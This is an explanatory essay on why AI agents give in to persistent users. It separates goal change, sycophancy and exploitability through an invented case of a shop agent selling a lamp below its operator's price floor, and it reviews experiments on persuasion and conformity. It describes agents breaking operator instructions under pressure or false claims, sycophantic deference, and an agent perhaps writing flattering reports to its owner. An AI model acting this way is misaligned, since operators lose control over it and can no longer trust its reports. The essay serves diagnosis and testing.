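# Why AI agents give in to persistent users: telling goal change, sycophancy and exploitability apart

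## Three explanations for an agent's concessions

AI agents are programs in which a language model chooses the next step and carries it out through tools such as email, a web browser or a payment system. The operator, the person or company that deploys an agent, writes its standing instructions and is then usually absent. Users, who have no authority to change those instructions, talk to the agent for days or weeks. Some want things the instructions forbid, and some get them by asking often enough. When an agent gives in, three explanations can look identical from the outside. The agent may have adopted the user's aim as its own (goal change), it may be giving one particular person what that person wants (sycophancy), or it may still be pursuing the operator's aim but have acted on something false (exploitability).

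Suppose an AI agent sells office equipment online, and its operator, the shop's owner, has told it to protect the margin and never to sell below 25% over cost. Companies have tried similar arrangements. In Anthropic's Project Vend, for example, the company's model Claude ran a small office shop. In our invented shop, a customer called Dana wants a desk lamp that cost the shop $40 and sells for $60, so the lowest permitted price is $50. On Monday she offers $42 and the agent refuses. Over the next four days she sends about thirty messages. She argues that a fair shop would charge charities like hers no more than it must. She writes that the agent has disappointed her. She falsely claims that the owner once promised charities a discount and that her office will order forty more lamps at full price next month. On Friday the agent sells her the lamp for $42.

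A concession is an act that departs from the operator's instructions in the persuader's favour. Here, Dana is the persuader and the sale is the concession. Any of her four approaches might have worked.

### Where a change can live

Training sets a language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a given text, and conversation normally doesn't change them. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025) describes deployed models as functions with fixed weights, where nothing carries over from one call to the next unless the surrounding software sends it again. So each time the agent answers Dana, the software sends the model the owner's instructions, the earlier messages and the new one. All of this must fit in the context window, the most text the model can take in at once. When a conversation outgrows the window, older text drops out, even if it is important.

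Agents that work for weeks therefore rely on stored memory, meaning notes, summaries or instruction files that they write in one session and read in a later one. The software pastes the notes back into the prompt, which Natangelo calls retrieval rather than retention.

Any change Dana made is therefore in the text the agent reads. If the agent wrote "charities pay close to cost" in its notes, next week's session starts from that line. Deleting the conversation and the notes would restore the agent as it was on Monday. (A developer could later carry the effect into the weights by training the model on records of such conversations, but that would be a separate change.) Goal change here means a change in the aims the model pursues given everything it now reads. This is a weaker claim than saying the model itself changed, and arguably too weak to be called goal change. The distinction matters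 little to an owner whose agent reads the same notes every morning, because the discounts continue until somebody edits the file.

### Definitions that could turn out false

An explanation that fits every outcome is no use for diagnosis, so each of the three needs a result that would count against it.

Goal change means that the agent now pursues the persuader's aim as its own, in new situations and without being asked. If Dana's argument about fairness had this effect, the agent should offer a discount on a lamp to the next charity that writes, before anyone there complains about the price. If it insists on $50 from that charity, the claim of goal change is wrong, or at least far too broad.

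Sycophancy means the agent yields because a particular person wants it to, and would not otherwise favour the outcome. Suppose the agent then sets a price for a similar buyer, and neither Dana nor that buyer will learn what it chose. If it picks $42 again, it probably didn't choose that price the first time to please Dana.

Exploitability means that the agent still pursues the operator's goal but is mistaken about the facts, someone's authority or the consequences. Forty lamps at full price would bring in $800 over cost, so an agent that believes the order is real might well give up a few dollars on one lamp to secure it. If the agent still offers $42 after being shown that no such order exists, the lie did not cause the concession.

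The falsehood matters because, had the order been real, the agent would have exceeded its instructions for a reason that the owner might accept. *FIGS* (2026), an evaluation of sycophancy over many turns of conversation, similarly treats relevant new facts as a reason for a model to abandon a supported position, but not insistence, distress or status. None of the definitions depends on what an agent feels. "Wants" and "believes" are shorthand for patterns in what it does when the circumstances vary.

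### The dispute over "sycophancy"

The word "sycophancy" needs more justification than the other two terms because researchers use it for different things. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. Of the experts, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they disagreed considerably about which of 24 behaviours qualify. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.184, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, while the reliability of the average across all 106 was 0.960. Researchers seem to agree roughly on which behaviours are more sycophantic than others, but they draw the boundary in different places. The highest-ranked behaviour was switching from a correct to an incorrect position after a user pushes back, which is fairly close to what Dana's agent did.

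The disagreement also affects measurements. Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, a benchmark of whether factual rebuttals change a model's answer, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures validation and indirectness in personal advice. As Ye and colleagues argue, the two benchmarks measure different behaviours under one name. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) adds that a model can flatter or excessively validate a user without changing its underlying judgment. An agent that praised Dana all week but still charged her $50 would not have made a concession.

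Researchers also disagree about whether sycophancy requires a motive. Ye and colleagues define sycophancy by a model's outputs and assume no motive, because experimenters can rarely observe one. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) rejects the word, arguing that a sycophant seeks personal advantage and a language model has no interests to advance. Both objections have some force, but we can still say what caused a concession without assuming a motive. "The agent yielded because Dana wanted it to" is a claim about what would have happened without Dana, and an experimenter can test it without deciding whether the agent has interests.

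A broader definition of sycophancy would make the explanations harder to tell apart. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) requires a cue from the user that invites agreement, a response that moves toward the cue, and a resulting loss of independent judgment. An agent that took the forty-lamp order on trust might meet all three conditions and so count as sycophantic, even though it was trying to make the owner money.

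Even sycophancy in the narrow sense may cover several mechanisms. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) used prompts to induce three kinds of agreement in the open model Gemma-2: warm accommodation, approval-seeking flattery and conflict avoidance. Across 948 situations, a classifier that saw only the replies' text identified the kind with 57.8% accuracy, while simple classifiers reading the model's internal activations separated the kinds perfectly from the fourteenth layer on. I would put less weight on the perfect separation than on the text classifier's poor accuracy.

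Different prompts produce different activations in a model, whatever they ask for. The classifiers still reached 96.7% when the pressure came only from the situation, but even then they may have been detecting the type of situation. Removing the directions the researchers had found changed the model's behaviour by less than 7%.

### What social psychology contributes

Psychologists faced the same diagnostic problem with people in the 1950s. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguishes two kinds of social influence. Normative influence moves a person to conform to another's positive expectations, and informational influence moves them to accept what another says as evidence about reality. Dana's disappointment is a normative influence, and her forty lamps are an informational one. Deutsch and Gerard observed that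 the two commonly occur together, so an experiment has to separate them.

Deutsch and Gerard's experiment used 101 students and an easy task, matching a line to one of three others. On 12 of every 18 judgments, the other participants unanimously gave a wrong answer. In one version, three accomplices sat in the room and gave their answers aloud. In another, the students sat behind partitions, pressed buttons, and saw lights that supposedly showed the others' choices. Over two series of judgments, students averaged 7.08 errors in the group's direction face to face and 5.92 anonymously. People who judged alone in an earlier experiment averaged well under one. Anonymity removed only about a sixth of the errors, and Deutsch and Gerard concluded that students also treated the others' answers as information. The measured gap probably understates the effect of anonymity, since many students had not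 realised that the others could not identify them.

A further version kept the partitions but promised theatre tickets to the most accurate groups. Errors nevertheless rose to 12.47, and seven of the fifteen students mentioned, without being asked, an obligation to the group. Removing the audience may therefore not be enough to detect people-pleasing.

Deutsch and Gerard also suggested that giving in once makes a person more susceptible afterwards. In their experiment, students who began with the harder series, judging lines from memory, made more errors over both series than those who began with the lines in view (5.71 against 4.12). Writing down their own answers first reduced students' errors, to 1.37 in the anonymous version.

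In *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (1958), the social psychologist Herbert Kelman distinguished three processes of social influence. In compliance, a person goes along to get a favourable reaction. In identification, a person adopts an opinion to maintain a relationship that forms part of their self-image, and believes it. In internalization, a person accepts the content because it fits their own values. Kelman had started with a contrast between saying something in public and accepting it in private, but found it too coarse for cases such as brainwashed prisoners, who seemed to believe their new opinions only with constant outside support.

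*Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006) describes an experiment designed to separate the processes by varying the speaker and the conditions under which people answered. Black college freshmen heard one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. One speaker appeared to control rewards and punishments, another was attractive, another was credible, and the last had none of these advantages. Each student then filled out three questionnaires, one with the speaker both watching (surveillance) and prominent in the student's mind (salience), one with the speaker prominent but not watching, and one with neither condition. The influence of the speaker with power over rewards depended on surveillance. The attractive speaker's influence depended on salience but not surveillance, and the credible speaker's depended on neither.

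Researchers have since applied such manipulations to language models, including in experiments on audience effects. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), for example, a model chooses which fruit to display in a room. Some prompts state that its colleagues have seen the room and recorded the wall colour and lighting, and others state that they have not. Separate prompts vary whether the colleagues will keep working with the model.

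### Where the comparison with people fails

In Kelman's (1961) *Processes of Opinion Change*, compliance corresponds fairly well to sycophancy, but internalization does not correspond to goal change. Internalization can occur when someone sees a new means to ends they already have, and it lapses when that means no longer looks best. This describes an agent that sold one lamp cheaply to win an order for forty. Such an agent would give the discount whether Dana was watching, absent or forgotten, and so would an agent whose goal had changed. Correcting the lie would distinguish the two, but Kelman's three questionnaires include no such step. His scheme has no clear place for a change in the ends themselves.

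In identification, an agent that has settled into the role of Dana's ally may favour her even when she cannot see the result, without doing the same for strangers. This is still sycophancy because the cause is a particular person, but a test that removes only surveillance would miss it. Removing salience as well is awkward with a language model, because four days of conversation with Dana remain in the context window even if the agent is told she will not see its answer.

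An agent may also concede without any social influence, because the user's position is repeated in its context. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, had six small open models answer questions, inserted six lines asserting a wrong answer, and asked again. With no speaker named, the inserted lines overturned 66.5% of initially correct answers, compared with 10.3% when the model was simply asked to double-check. Attributing the lines to a panel of experts raised the 66.5% figure to 79.4%, while attributing them to "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on lowered it to 57.4%. The models had at most nine billion parameters and were answering test questions, so these percentages are weak evidence about a current agent in a long negotiation. But the confound is general, and thirty messages containing "$42" might pull a model toward $42 even if it isn't trying to please the user and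 hasn't accepted a false claim.

The same confound complicates Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models*, who argue that deference to one user and conformity to a group share an internal mechanism. They write *L* for the raw score that a model gives an answer, and define a social signal *S* and a resistance *I*:

*S* = *L*(false answer, with social cue) − *L*(false answer, neutral prompt)

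*I* = *L*(true answer, neutral prompt) − *L*(false answer, neutral prompt)

The model should yield when *S* exceeds *I*. If the cue leaves the true answer's score unchanged, this is just the condition for the false answer to overtake it, so the rule is closer to a restatement of the definitions than to a finding about social pressure. Unless the neutral prompt also asserts the false answer, *S* mixes the effect of the speaker with the effect of the words.

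### What each explanation predicts

For Dana's lamp, the explanations in their pure forms lead to these expectations:

| Event | Goal change | Sycophancy | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana leaves and will not learn of later prices | The agent keeps discounting, even for charities that do not ask | The agent returns to the $50 floor | The agent keeps discounting wherever the false claim seems to apply |
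| Someone corrects the false claims | The discount stands | The discount stands while Dana still wants it | The agent withdraws the discount |
| The agent gives its reasons | It defends low prices for charities, to the owner as well as to Dana | Its reasons shift with the listener | It cites the promised order or the owner's supposed permission |
| Reset, with stored memory erased | The discount disappears | The discount disappears until someone presses again | The discount disappears until someone repeats the lie |
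| Reset, with stored memory kept | The discount returns for any charity, if the notes contain the new aim | The discount returns for Dana, if she presses or the notes record her wishes | The discount returns if the notes contain the false claim |
| The owner restates the rule | The agent objects or looks for a way round it | The agent obeys, then yields when Dana returns | The agent obeys if the lie concerned permission; if it concerned the order, it may still think the discount serves the margin |

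Erasing all of the agent's text is a poor way to tell the three explanations apart, because each says the change is stored in text, so erasing it would undo the change in every case. The agent's stated reasons are also weak evidence, since Hu and Qu found that a model's explanation of its new answer rarely mentions the pressure that led to it. Mixed cases are likely. Kelman cautioned that his processes seldom occur in pure form, and an agent might first yield to please Dana and later write the discount into its notes as shop policy.

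### Why the answer matters

Kelman argued in 1958 that to predict what a person will do next, one must know the nature and depth of the change in them. On Friday evening, the shop owner needs to know the same about the agent. If its goal has changed, customers who never met Dana will get discounts they did not request. Blocking Dana's account would not stop this, so the owner has to find the text that contains the new goal, rewrite it and review every sale made since the change.

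If the agent is sycophantic, the next insistent customer will get as good a deal as Dana did. The owner may not find out, because the agent may also write its sales reports to please the owner. A sensible fix is to make the decision outside the conversation, for example by sending each discount request to a separate model call that is given the cost and the price but not the customer's pleading.

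An exploitable agent needs better information. The owner can require a signed purchase order before any bulk discount and send permissions through a channel that customers cannot imitate. The risk depends more on how convincing the lie is than on how long the customer persists, and one good forged message might achieve in a minute what took Dana four days. Training the agent to withstand pressure would do little to prevent this, and could make matters worse if the agent also learned to disregard true information from customers.

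## Checking that persuasion caused the change

The shop owner should find out whether Dana's messages worked before asking why. The agent might have sold a lamp for $42 to anyone who asked on Friday. Four days of talk on any subject may have made it less likely to keep to the price floor, its pricing may vary at random, or the software around the model may have cut the owner's instructions from the prompt. Each of these would leave the same sales record as successful persuasion.

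We can rule them out by comparing Dana's conversation with a neutral control, a run of the same length and structure in which nobody tries to persuade the agent. Models change their answers a great deal even in such runs.

### An experiment with three arms

Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) used a neutral control to study what they call persuasion propagation, meaning the effect of persuasion on later tasks that have nothing to do with its subject. An agent first chose a side on a contested issue, such as university tenure or research into climate geoengineering. What came next depended on the arm:

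- **No added content:** the agent went straight to the later task.
- **Neutral control:** the agent received a prompt that argued for nothing, such as a request for a cookie recipe.
- **Persuasion:** the agent read one sentence arguing for the side it had rejected. Another model wrote the sentence, using logic, authority, evidence, urgency or anchoring (making a large demand first so that a smaller one seems reasonable).

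In the second and third arms, the agent then had to say whether it agreed with the target position, restate that position, and name a consideration it would apply in future.

To measure how readily positions changed, the researchers asked for the agent's position again right after the exposure, then once more after eight unrelated distractor questions and answers. They counted a change as persistent if it remained at the final question, and as faded if the agent had returned to its first answer. With two options, an agent answering at random would produce a "persistent" change a quarter of the time. The argument also stayed in the context window during the distractors, so persistence here is much weaker than surviving a reset.

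### Positions that moved without a tactic

The experiment included runs with no persuasion tactic, and many positions changed in those too (all figures are percentages of runs):

| Model | Persisted, no tactic | Faded, no tactic | No change, no tactic | Persisted, with a tactic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 51.5 | 28.6 | 19.9 | 63.3–69.4 |
| mistral-nemo-12b | 32.7 | 5.6 | 61.7 | 41.8–45.9 |
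| llama-3.1-8b | 86.7 | 0.5 | 12.8 | 65.8–80.6 |

With gpt-4.1-nano, about 80% of positions changed at first even without a tactic, compared with 85–91% with one. The tactics had a larger effect on whether changes lasted. About 64% of the initial changes lasted through the distractors without a tactic, compared with 73–77% with one.

Persuasion caused at least (*P* − *N*)/*P* of the changes in the persuasion runs, where *P* is the share of persuasion runs that end in a change and *N* is the share of comparison runs that do. For gpt-4.1-nano, this minimum is 19% to 26%, depending on the tactic. The true share could be higher, because persuasion may also have prevented some changes that would have happened without it.

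With llama-3.1-8b, every tactic changed the model's position less often than no tactic did, so the calculation gives no evidence that persuasion caused any of the changes. The reason isn't clear. The runs without a tactic may have kept the commitment steps. If so, a request to endorse the other side may have been enough to change the model's position, and an explicit argument may have given it something to resist. An experimenter who ran only the persuasion arm would have seen up to 81% of positions change and concluded that the model was very easy to persuade.

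### Effects on later, unrelated work

Jeong and colleagues then gave gpt-4.1-nano agents a coding problem or a web research task. After persuasion, agents spent 56% longer on web research and visited 16.3% more domains than after the neutral control. These numbers look different beside the arm with no added content:

| Average per run | No added content | Neutral control | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
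| Web research, seconds | 83.1 | 61.5 | 95.9 |
| Web research, domains visited | 2.47 | 2.08 | 2.42 |
| Coding, seconds | 21.4 | 51.0 | 25.2 |

Compared with no added content, persuasion lengthened web research by only 15% and left the number of domains almost unchanged. The neutral conversation had a larger effect, cutting research time by a quarter and more than doubling coding time. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that the persuasion runs mostly resemble the runs with no added content, but they keep the neutral control as their main comparison because it matches the length and structure of the persuasive conversation. That choice is reasonable, but the 56% partly reflects the effect of the neutral conversation.

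Whether the persuasion succeeded made little difference to the agents' later work. Agents that had changed sides spent an average of 94.8 seconds on web research, compared with 97.9 seconds for agents that had not. Across combinations of tactic and assigned personality, a higher rate of persistent change did not reliably predict larger effects on later work. The extra text seems to have affected the agents whether or not they accepted its argument. So if the shop's agent starts answering suppliers more slowly after a week with Dana, this is poor evidence that she persuaded it of anything.

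### Repetition without a speaker

A neutral control removes both the persuader and the claim the persuader keeps making. An experimenter can separate their effects by keeping the claim but not attributing it to anyone. When Hu and Qu did this, a model abandoned two-thirds of its correct answers after seeing unattributed wrong ones.

The other controls help explain that result. Six neutral reminders, such as a line asking the model to review the question carefully, overturned 19.7% of correct answers, about twice as many as a single request to double-check. Asserting an option that did not exist overturned 15.2%, so the model needed a real option to switch to. In a follow-up with two of the models, one unattributed line giving an answer changed 91.6% of correct answers, while the same answer from one named person changed 51.3%. Six unattributed lines changed 74.7%, and six people changed 62.7%.

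Hu and Qu suggest that the models treat an asserted answer as evidence. The lines had much less effect when a short preface described them as an unrelated random string. If Dana's repeated "$42" moved the shop's agent this way, comparing her messages with a neutral conversation could not reveal it.

### Drift in long conversations

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested larger models over longer interactions. They asked each model for its position, let it debate, read or do research, and asked again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions. It changed 72.7% when the other model used factual information to persuade it. Reading alone had smaller effects. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its positions on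 political questions and GPT-5 changed 13.5%.

The shifts after reading generally matched the politics of the text, so length alone cannot explain them. They also didn't depend on the passages that addressed the question. When the researchers masked up to 200 of the most relevant sentences in conservative texts given to Grok 4, the rate of change stayed between 83% and 90%, compared with 90% for the full text. A general slant may therefore be enough to cause a shift, and a supposedly neutral customer who chats about how charities are struggling could lower the lamp's price without mentioning it.

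Geng and colleagues mainly compare each model with itself before and after a run, without an equally long run on neutral material, so it is hard to tell how much of the change is ordinary instability. They also gave the models tools whose use implied a position, so that they could check actions as well as words. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9% of its stated positions but 40.0% of its actions. A test of the shop's agent should therefore record what it charges as well as what it says about discounts.

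Instructions can also weaken when nobody argues against them. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested 12 models on a scripted software-debugging task. Mistral Large 3 followed a ban on bullet points in 73% of runs at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16, while it always included a required incident number. Gemma 4 31B showed almost no decline. These were arbitrary formatting rules, and a price floor may hold up better, but "never sell below 25% over cost" is also a prohibition, so it could weaken in the same way.

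A model can break a rule that it still remembers. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) had seven models develop research proposals under fixed constraints. In one arm the user pressed for more novelty and more components, and in another the user only typed "Continue." Compared with "Continue," pressure lowered adherence by about a third of a point on a scale from 0 to 4. Yet the models were 97.3% accurate when asked to restate the constraints. Asking the shop's agent for its price floor is therefore a useful way to check whether it has forgotten the floor, but a correct answer doesn't show that the agent will keep to it.

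A neutral conversation is hard to design. Kruthof warns that even "Continue." invites a model to elaborate and may act as mild pressure. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) summarises work by Prasad, who ran 80,433 trials on six models. The length of the earlier conversation reliably affected sycophancy only in smaller models, and whether that conversation leaned toward agreement or correction mattered much more. Models also have their own defaults. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), copies of the same model discussed a topic with no assigned side, and each model settled at its own level of support. A shop agent could settle at its own level of generosity in the same way, whoever the customer is.

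### The agent's software and plain chance

Scaffolding, the software that turns a model into an agent, controls what the model sees and when it can answer again. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) asked six models whether hotel reviews were genuine or fabricated, then sent scripted follow-ups. The models changed 4–11% of their verdicts when asked, "Are you sure? Please reconsider your answer", and 15.5–34% when told that they were wrong and that the user believed the opposite. The difference between the two rates was 11.5 to 23 percentage points for each model. This difference is a fairer estimate of the effect of pushback than the raw rate, because models change some verdicts when merely asked to reconsider.

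Jittham's other figures are less dependable. The main result is a 12.8-point rise in the share of reviews that models called truthful, but the per-model results average 11.2 points. The reported flips also imply that accuracy should have fallen by about 13 points, roughly twice the reported drop of 6.3. The "scaffolding" consisted of extra turns of conversation, without tools or planning, so the experiment actually tests the effect of asking a model twice.

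*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) provides better evidence about agent software. It compares six models run directly with the same models run inside three kinds of scaffold. Two of the scaffolds made little difference on average across four safety benchmarks. The third, map-reduce, splits a question among several model calls and merges their answers. On the same sycophancy questions, it made Claude Opus 4.6 more sycophantic by 16.8 percentage points and Llama 4 less sycophantic by 18.8. Map-reduce usually removed the multiple-choice options before passing the question on, so the models were answering a different question. A shop agent that summarises old messages could similarly lose the price floor, and a concession it makes on Friday could be the result of a software update on Thursday.

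Chance is easier to deal with, as long as researchers run each test more than once. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at software tasks and found that an agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they counted. Scores still varied at temperature zero, the setting that makes a model's word choice least random.

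### How far the results carry to current models

These percentages are a poor guide to current models. Jeong and colleagues tested only small models, as did Hu and Qu, while Jittham and Geng each tested models from 2025 or earlier. The newest models covered here, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, date from early 2026, and their makers have since replaced them. Newer models may still give in to persuasion. GPT-5 moved more than Claude Sonnet 4 in debate, and in the one model family that Hu and Qu tested at several sizes, larger models gave in more often.

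Models also differ greatly. Under identical pressure, the share of Kruthof's runs in which the model broke or stretched a constraint it could still restate ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. (Claude Opus 4.6 judged the runs for these figures, and GPT-5.4 gave higher rates for every model when it was the judge.) The owner therefore has to test the exact model and software that run the shop. That test can measure sale prices directly, without a judge.

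### A recipe for the shop

Start every run from a copy of the agent as it was on Monday morning, with the same notes and stock. End every run with the same request, in the same words, to buy the lamp for $42. Between the two, run four arms:

1. **No added content.** The request comes first and alone.
2. **Neutral control.** A customer sends about thirty messages over four simulated days, matched to Dana's in length and timing. They concern delivery, bulbs and opening hours, and never price, charity or disappointment.
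3. **Unattributed figure.** The same neutral conversation also contains lines giving $42 as the lamp's price, as often as Dana mentioned it, with no speaker. They should not look like an official price list, which would be a deception about authority.
4. **Persuasion.** The agent receives Dana's actual messages.

The experimenter keeps the model version, temperature, tools, owner's instructions, lamp's cost and the software's rules for shortening or summarising old messages the same in every arm. They discard each copy of the agent after its run so that its notes cannot affect the next one, and repeat each arm enough times to distinguish a real difference from chance.

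The test needs a record of the final price, the first message in which the agent offers less than $50, the tool calls and any notes the agent writes. It also needs the complete prompt behind each reply, because that is the only way to check whether the owner's rule was still in it. At the end, the experimenter can ask a separate copy of the agent to state the price floor, so that the question doesn't remind the agent under test.

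Suppose that out of 20 runs per arm, the agent sells at $42 once after the bare request, 4 times after the neutral conversation, 9 times with the unattributed figure and 16 times after Dana's messages. Then at least three-quarters of the sales in Dana's arm, (16 − 4)/16, would not have happened after the neutral conversation. If the agent had sold 15 times after the neutral conversation, the owner's problem would be long conversations, and restating the rule every day might help more than blocking Dana. If it had sold 15 times after the bare request, it was probably never following the rule.

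In the first case, repeating the figure could account for 5 of the 12 extra sales. The other 7 depend on something else in Dana's messages, perhaps the lies.

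## Testing whether the agent was deceived

Dana told the agent two lies, and either could explain some of the sales that a neutral conversation would not have produced. If the agent gave in only because it believed her, it should return to the $50 floor once it learns the truth. To test this, an experimenter lists Dana's claims and reruns the conversation in three ways: with the false claims corrected, with weaker evidence for them, and with a way for the agent to check them.

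### Listing the claims

The list should include everything the agent could have taken as a reason to sell, including things that Dana only implied:

| What Dana told the agent | Status | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The owner once promised charities a discount | False | The owner's records |
| Her office will order forty lamps at full price | False | A signed purchase order |
| Her office is a charity | Unverified | A public register |
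| A fair shop charges charities no more than it must | A value judgment | Nothing |
| The agent has disappointed her | Unverifiable | Nothing the shop can look up |

*Pander Score* (2026) measures how far models defer to users. It uses questions on which a user is unlikely to know anything the model doesn't, so that it doesn't count reasonable responses to new evidence as sycophancy. A test set in a shop can't do that, because Dana would know more than the agent about what her office plans to buy. Customers also made false claims to Claudius, the agent that ran the shop in Project Vend.

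### Correcting the claims

The quickest test is to correct the agent after the sale and see what it charges Dana for a second lamp. But the lie remains in the context window, along with everything the agent wrote while believing it. In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025), models read misinformation and then answered questions within their knowledge. Explicitly telling the models to correct the misinformation helped five of them, but those five still fell 10% to 72% short of their original accuracy.

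Correcting the supposed promise also leaves in place any notes the agent based on it, such as "charities pay close to cost." *STALE* (2026), a benchmark for agents with long memories, tests whether an agent notices that a new observation invalidates an old memory and then updates other memories that depended on it.

It is better to rerun the conversation from a copy saved just before Dana's first lie. In some runs her messages stay the same, and in others a record lookup gives the agent the truth before it sets the price. The lookup should supply only that fact. A message from the owner denying the promise would also remind the agent that the owner is paying attention, which could restore the price floor by itself. The reruns show whether the lie started the concession, while a correction after the sale shows whether the lie is still sustaining it.

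Models can abandon conclusions that they have good reason to keep, so a concession that disappears after a correction doesn't prove that the agent was deceived. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, gave ten open-weight models a simple rule: choose the candidate with priority, or the highest scorer if nobody has priority. The models all chose correctly, and the researchers then withdrew the chosen candidate's priority. When this made another candidate the right choice, the models switched correctly 93.1% of the time. When the original candidate also had the highest score, and so was still the right choice, they kept it only 46.7% of the time. Asking for brief reasoning raised this to 74.5%.

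The shop's agent might likewise withdraw the discount just because someone told it something was wrong. A useful control is to correct a detail that doesn't affect the price, such as the floor Dana's office is on.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a correction can fail. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) showed four small open models the answers of six simulated peers. Models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers when the peers were divided and 62.9% when the peers all gave a wrong answer. Unanimous correct peers had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that models fixed from 32.7% with divided peers to 51.5%. This gap is probably partly because the questions the models had got wrong were harder for them. The peers also gave no reasons. A one-line denial may therefore be too weak to undo four days of messages, and the correction should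 include evidence.

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) adds that models seldom retract their own wrong answers, and fail to do so when they still internally treat the answer as correct. So if the agent still gives the discount after the correction, the experimenter should ask a separate copy of it whether the forty-lamp order exists. If the copy still expects the order, the correction didn't work and the run provides no evidence about the lie's effect. If the copy knows there is no order and the agent still sells at $42, something other than belief in the order is sustaining the discount.

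With two lies, it makes sense to correct each alone and then both. Suppose the agent sells at $42 in this many of 20 runs:

| Version of Dana's conversation | Sales at $42 |
|---|---|
| As she sent it | 16 |
| Irrelevant detail corrected | 15 |
| Promise corrected | 15 |
| Order corrected | 11 |
| Both lies corrected | 10 |

The imaginary order therefore accounts for most of the lies' effect. The final count of 10 sales is close to the 9 that the unattributed "$42" produced in the earlier test, so fairness and disappointment seem to have added little. But a gap of five or six sales in 20 runs could be luck, so the owner would want many more runs before relying on it.

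### Weakening the source

When nobody knows whether a claim is true, the experimenter can't correct it but can still vary how much reason the agent has to believe it. In one set of runs, Dana might forward a note from her purchasing manager, and in another she might mention something she overheard in the lift. An agent that gives the discount because it expects the order should give it less often in the second set.

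Dana must remain the customer in both. If a stranger made the claim, the agent might refuse because it isn't trying to please a stranger, so either sycophancy or exploitability could explain the result. The claim must also be equally plausible in both. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) uses conflicting claims of equal plausibility to isolate the effect of the source.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, ran a test of this kind on four frontier models, two from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). They selected multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly from MMLU-Pro, a hard test covering many academic subjects. They then asked each question again with an added sentence endorsing a wrong answer. To make the wrong answer tempting, they chose the one that another model, Llama-3.3-70B, scored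 highest. They attributed the same wrong answer to different sources: the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool.

Every kind of source changed some answers. Apparently credible sources did so far more often than the user, and the user did so more often than a neutral third party such as a friend. When the sentence described the source as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, models followed it more often as the figure rose. Most models were also nearly as likely to follow a user who reported a tool's answer as to follow the tool itself. This is a risk for the shop because Dana may only need to describe a purchase order rather than forge one.

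In another experiment, the user and an outside source endorsed different wrong answers in the same prompt. Shapira and colleagues swapped the answers between them so that neither had the more tempting one throughout. When models changed their answer, they sided with the more trustworthy source more often than with the user, in many cases by a large margin. A model that mainly wanted to please the user should have done the reverse. (The paper also varied who would see the answer, which is a test of the audience effect.)

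Some models pay little attention to a source's record, however. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, ran a similar test on four other models in five languages. The figures are the percentage of previously correct answers that switched to the planted one:

| Model | Source "correct 20% of the time" | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 20.3 |
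| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3 | 8.8 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3 | 28.2 | 25.9 |

Qwen3 followed a source that was usually wrong as readily as one that was usually right, and GPT-5.4 rarely followed either. So if weakening Dana's evidence doesn't change the agent's behaviour, the agent may be insensitive to descriptions of how reliable evidence is. The experimenter can check this first by varying the evidence for an unrelated claim, such as a rumour about a delivery delay.

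### Sycophancy as misweighted updating

Shapira and colleagues conclude more broadly from these results that factual sycophancy, meaning deference to a user's mistaken belief, comes from a process that is usually good. Models revise their answers in response to information in their context, and in the researchers' view, sycophancy occurs when this process gives the user's bare assertion more weight than it deserves. They judge that weight by the support available at the time, not by whether the assertion turns out to be true.

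Bayes' rule gives a standard for how much weight is right. Write the odds of an answer as its probability divided by the probability of all the others. When a source endorses an answer, the log of those odds should change as follows:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log [*P*(endorsed if right) / *P*(endorsed if wrong)]

On a question with four options, a source that is right 90% of the time and spreads its errors evenly has a ratio of 0.9/(0.1/3) = 27, which adds about 3.3. A user who picks at random has a ratio of 1 and adds nothing.

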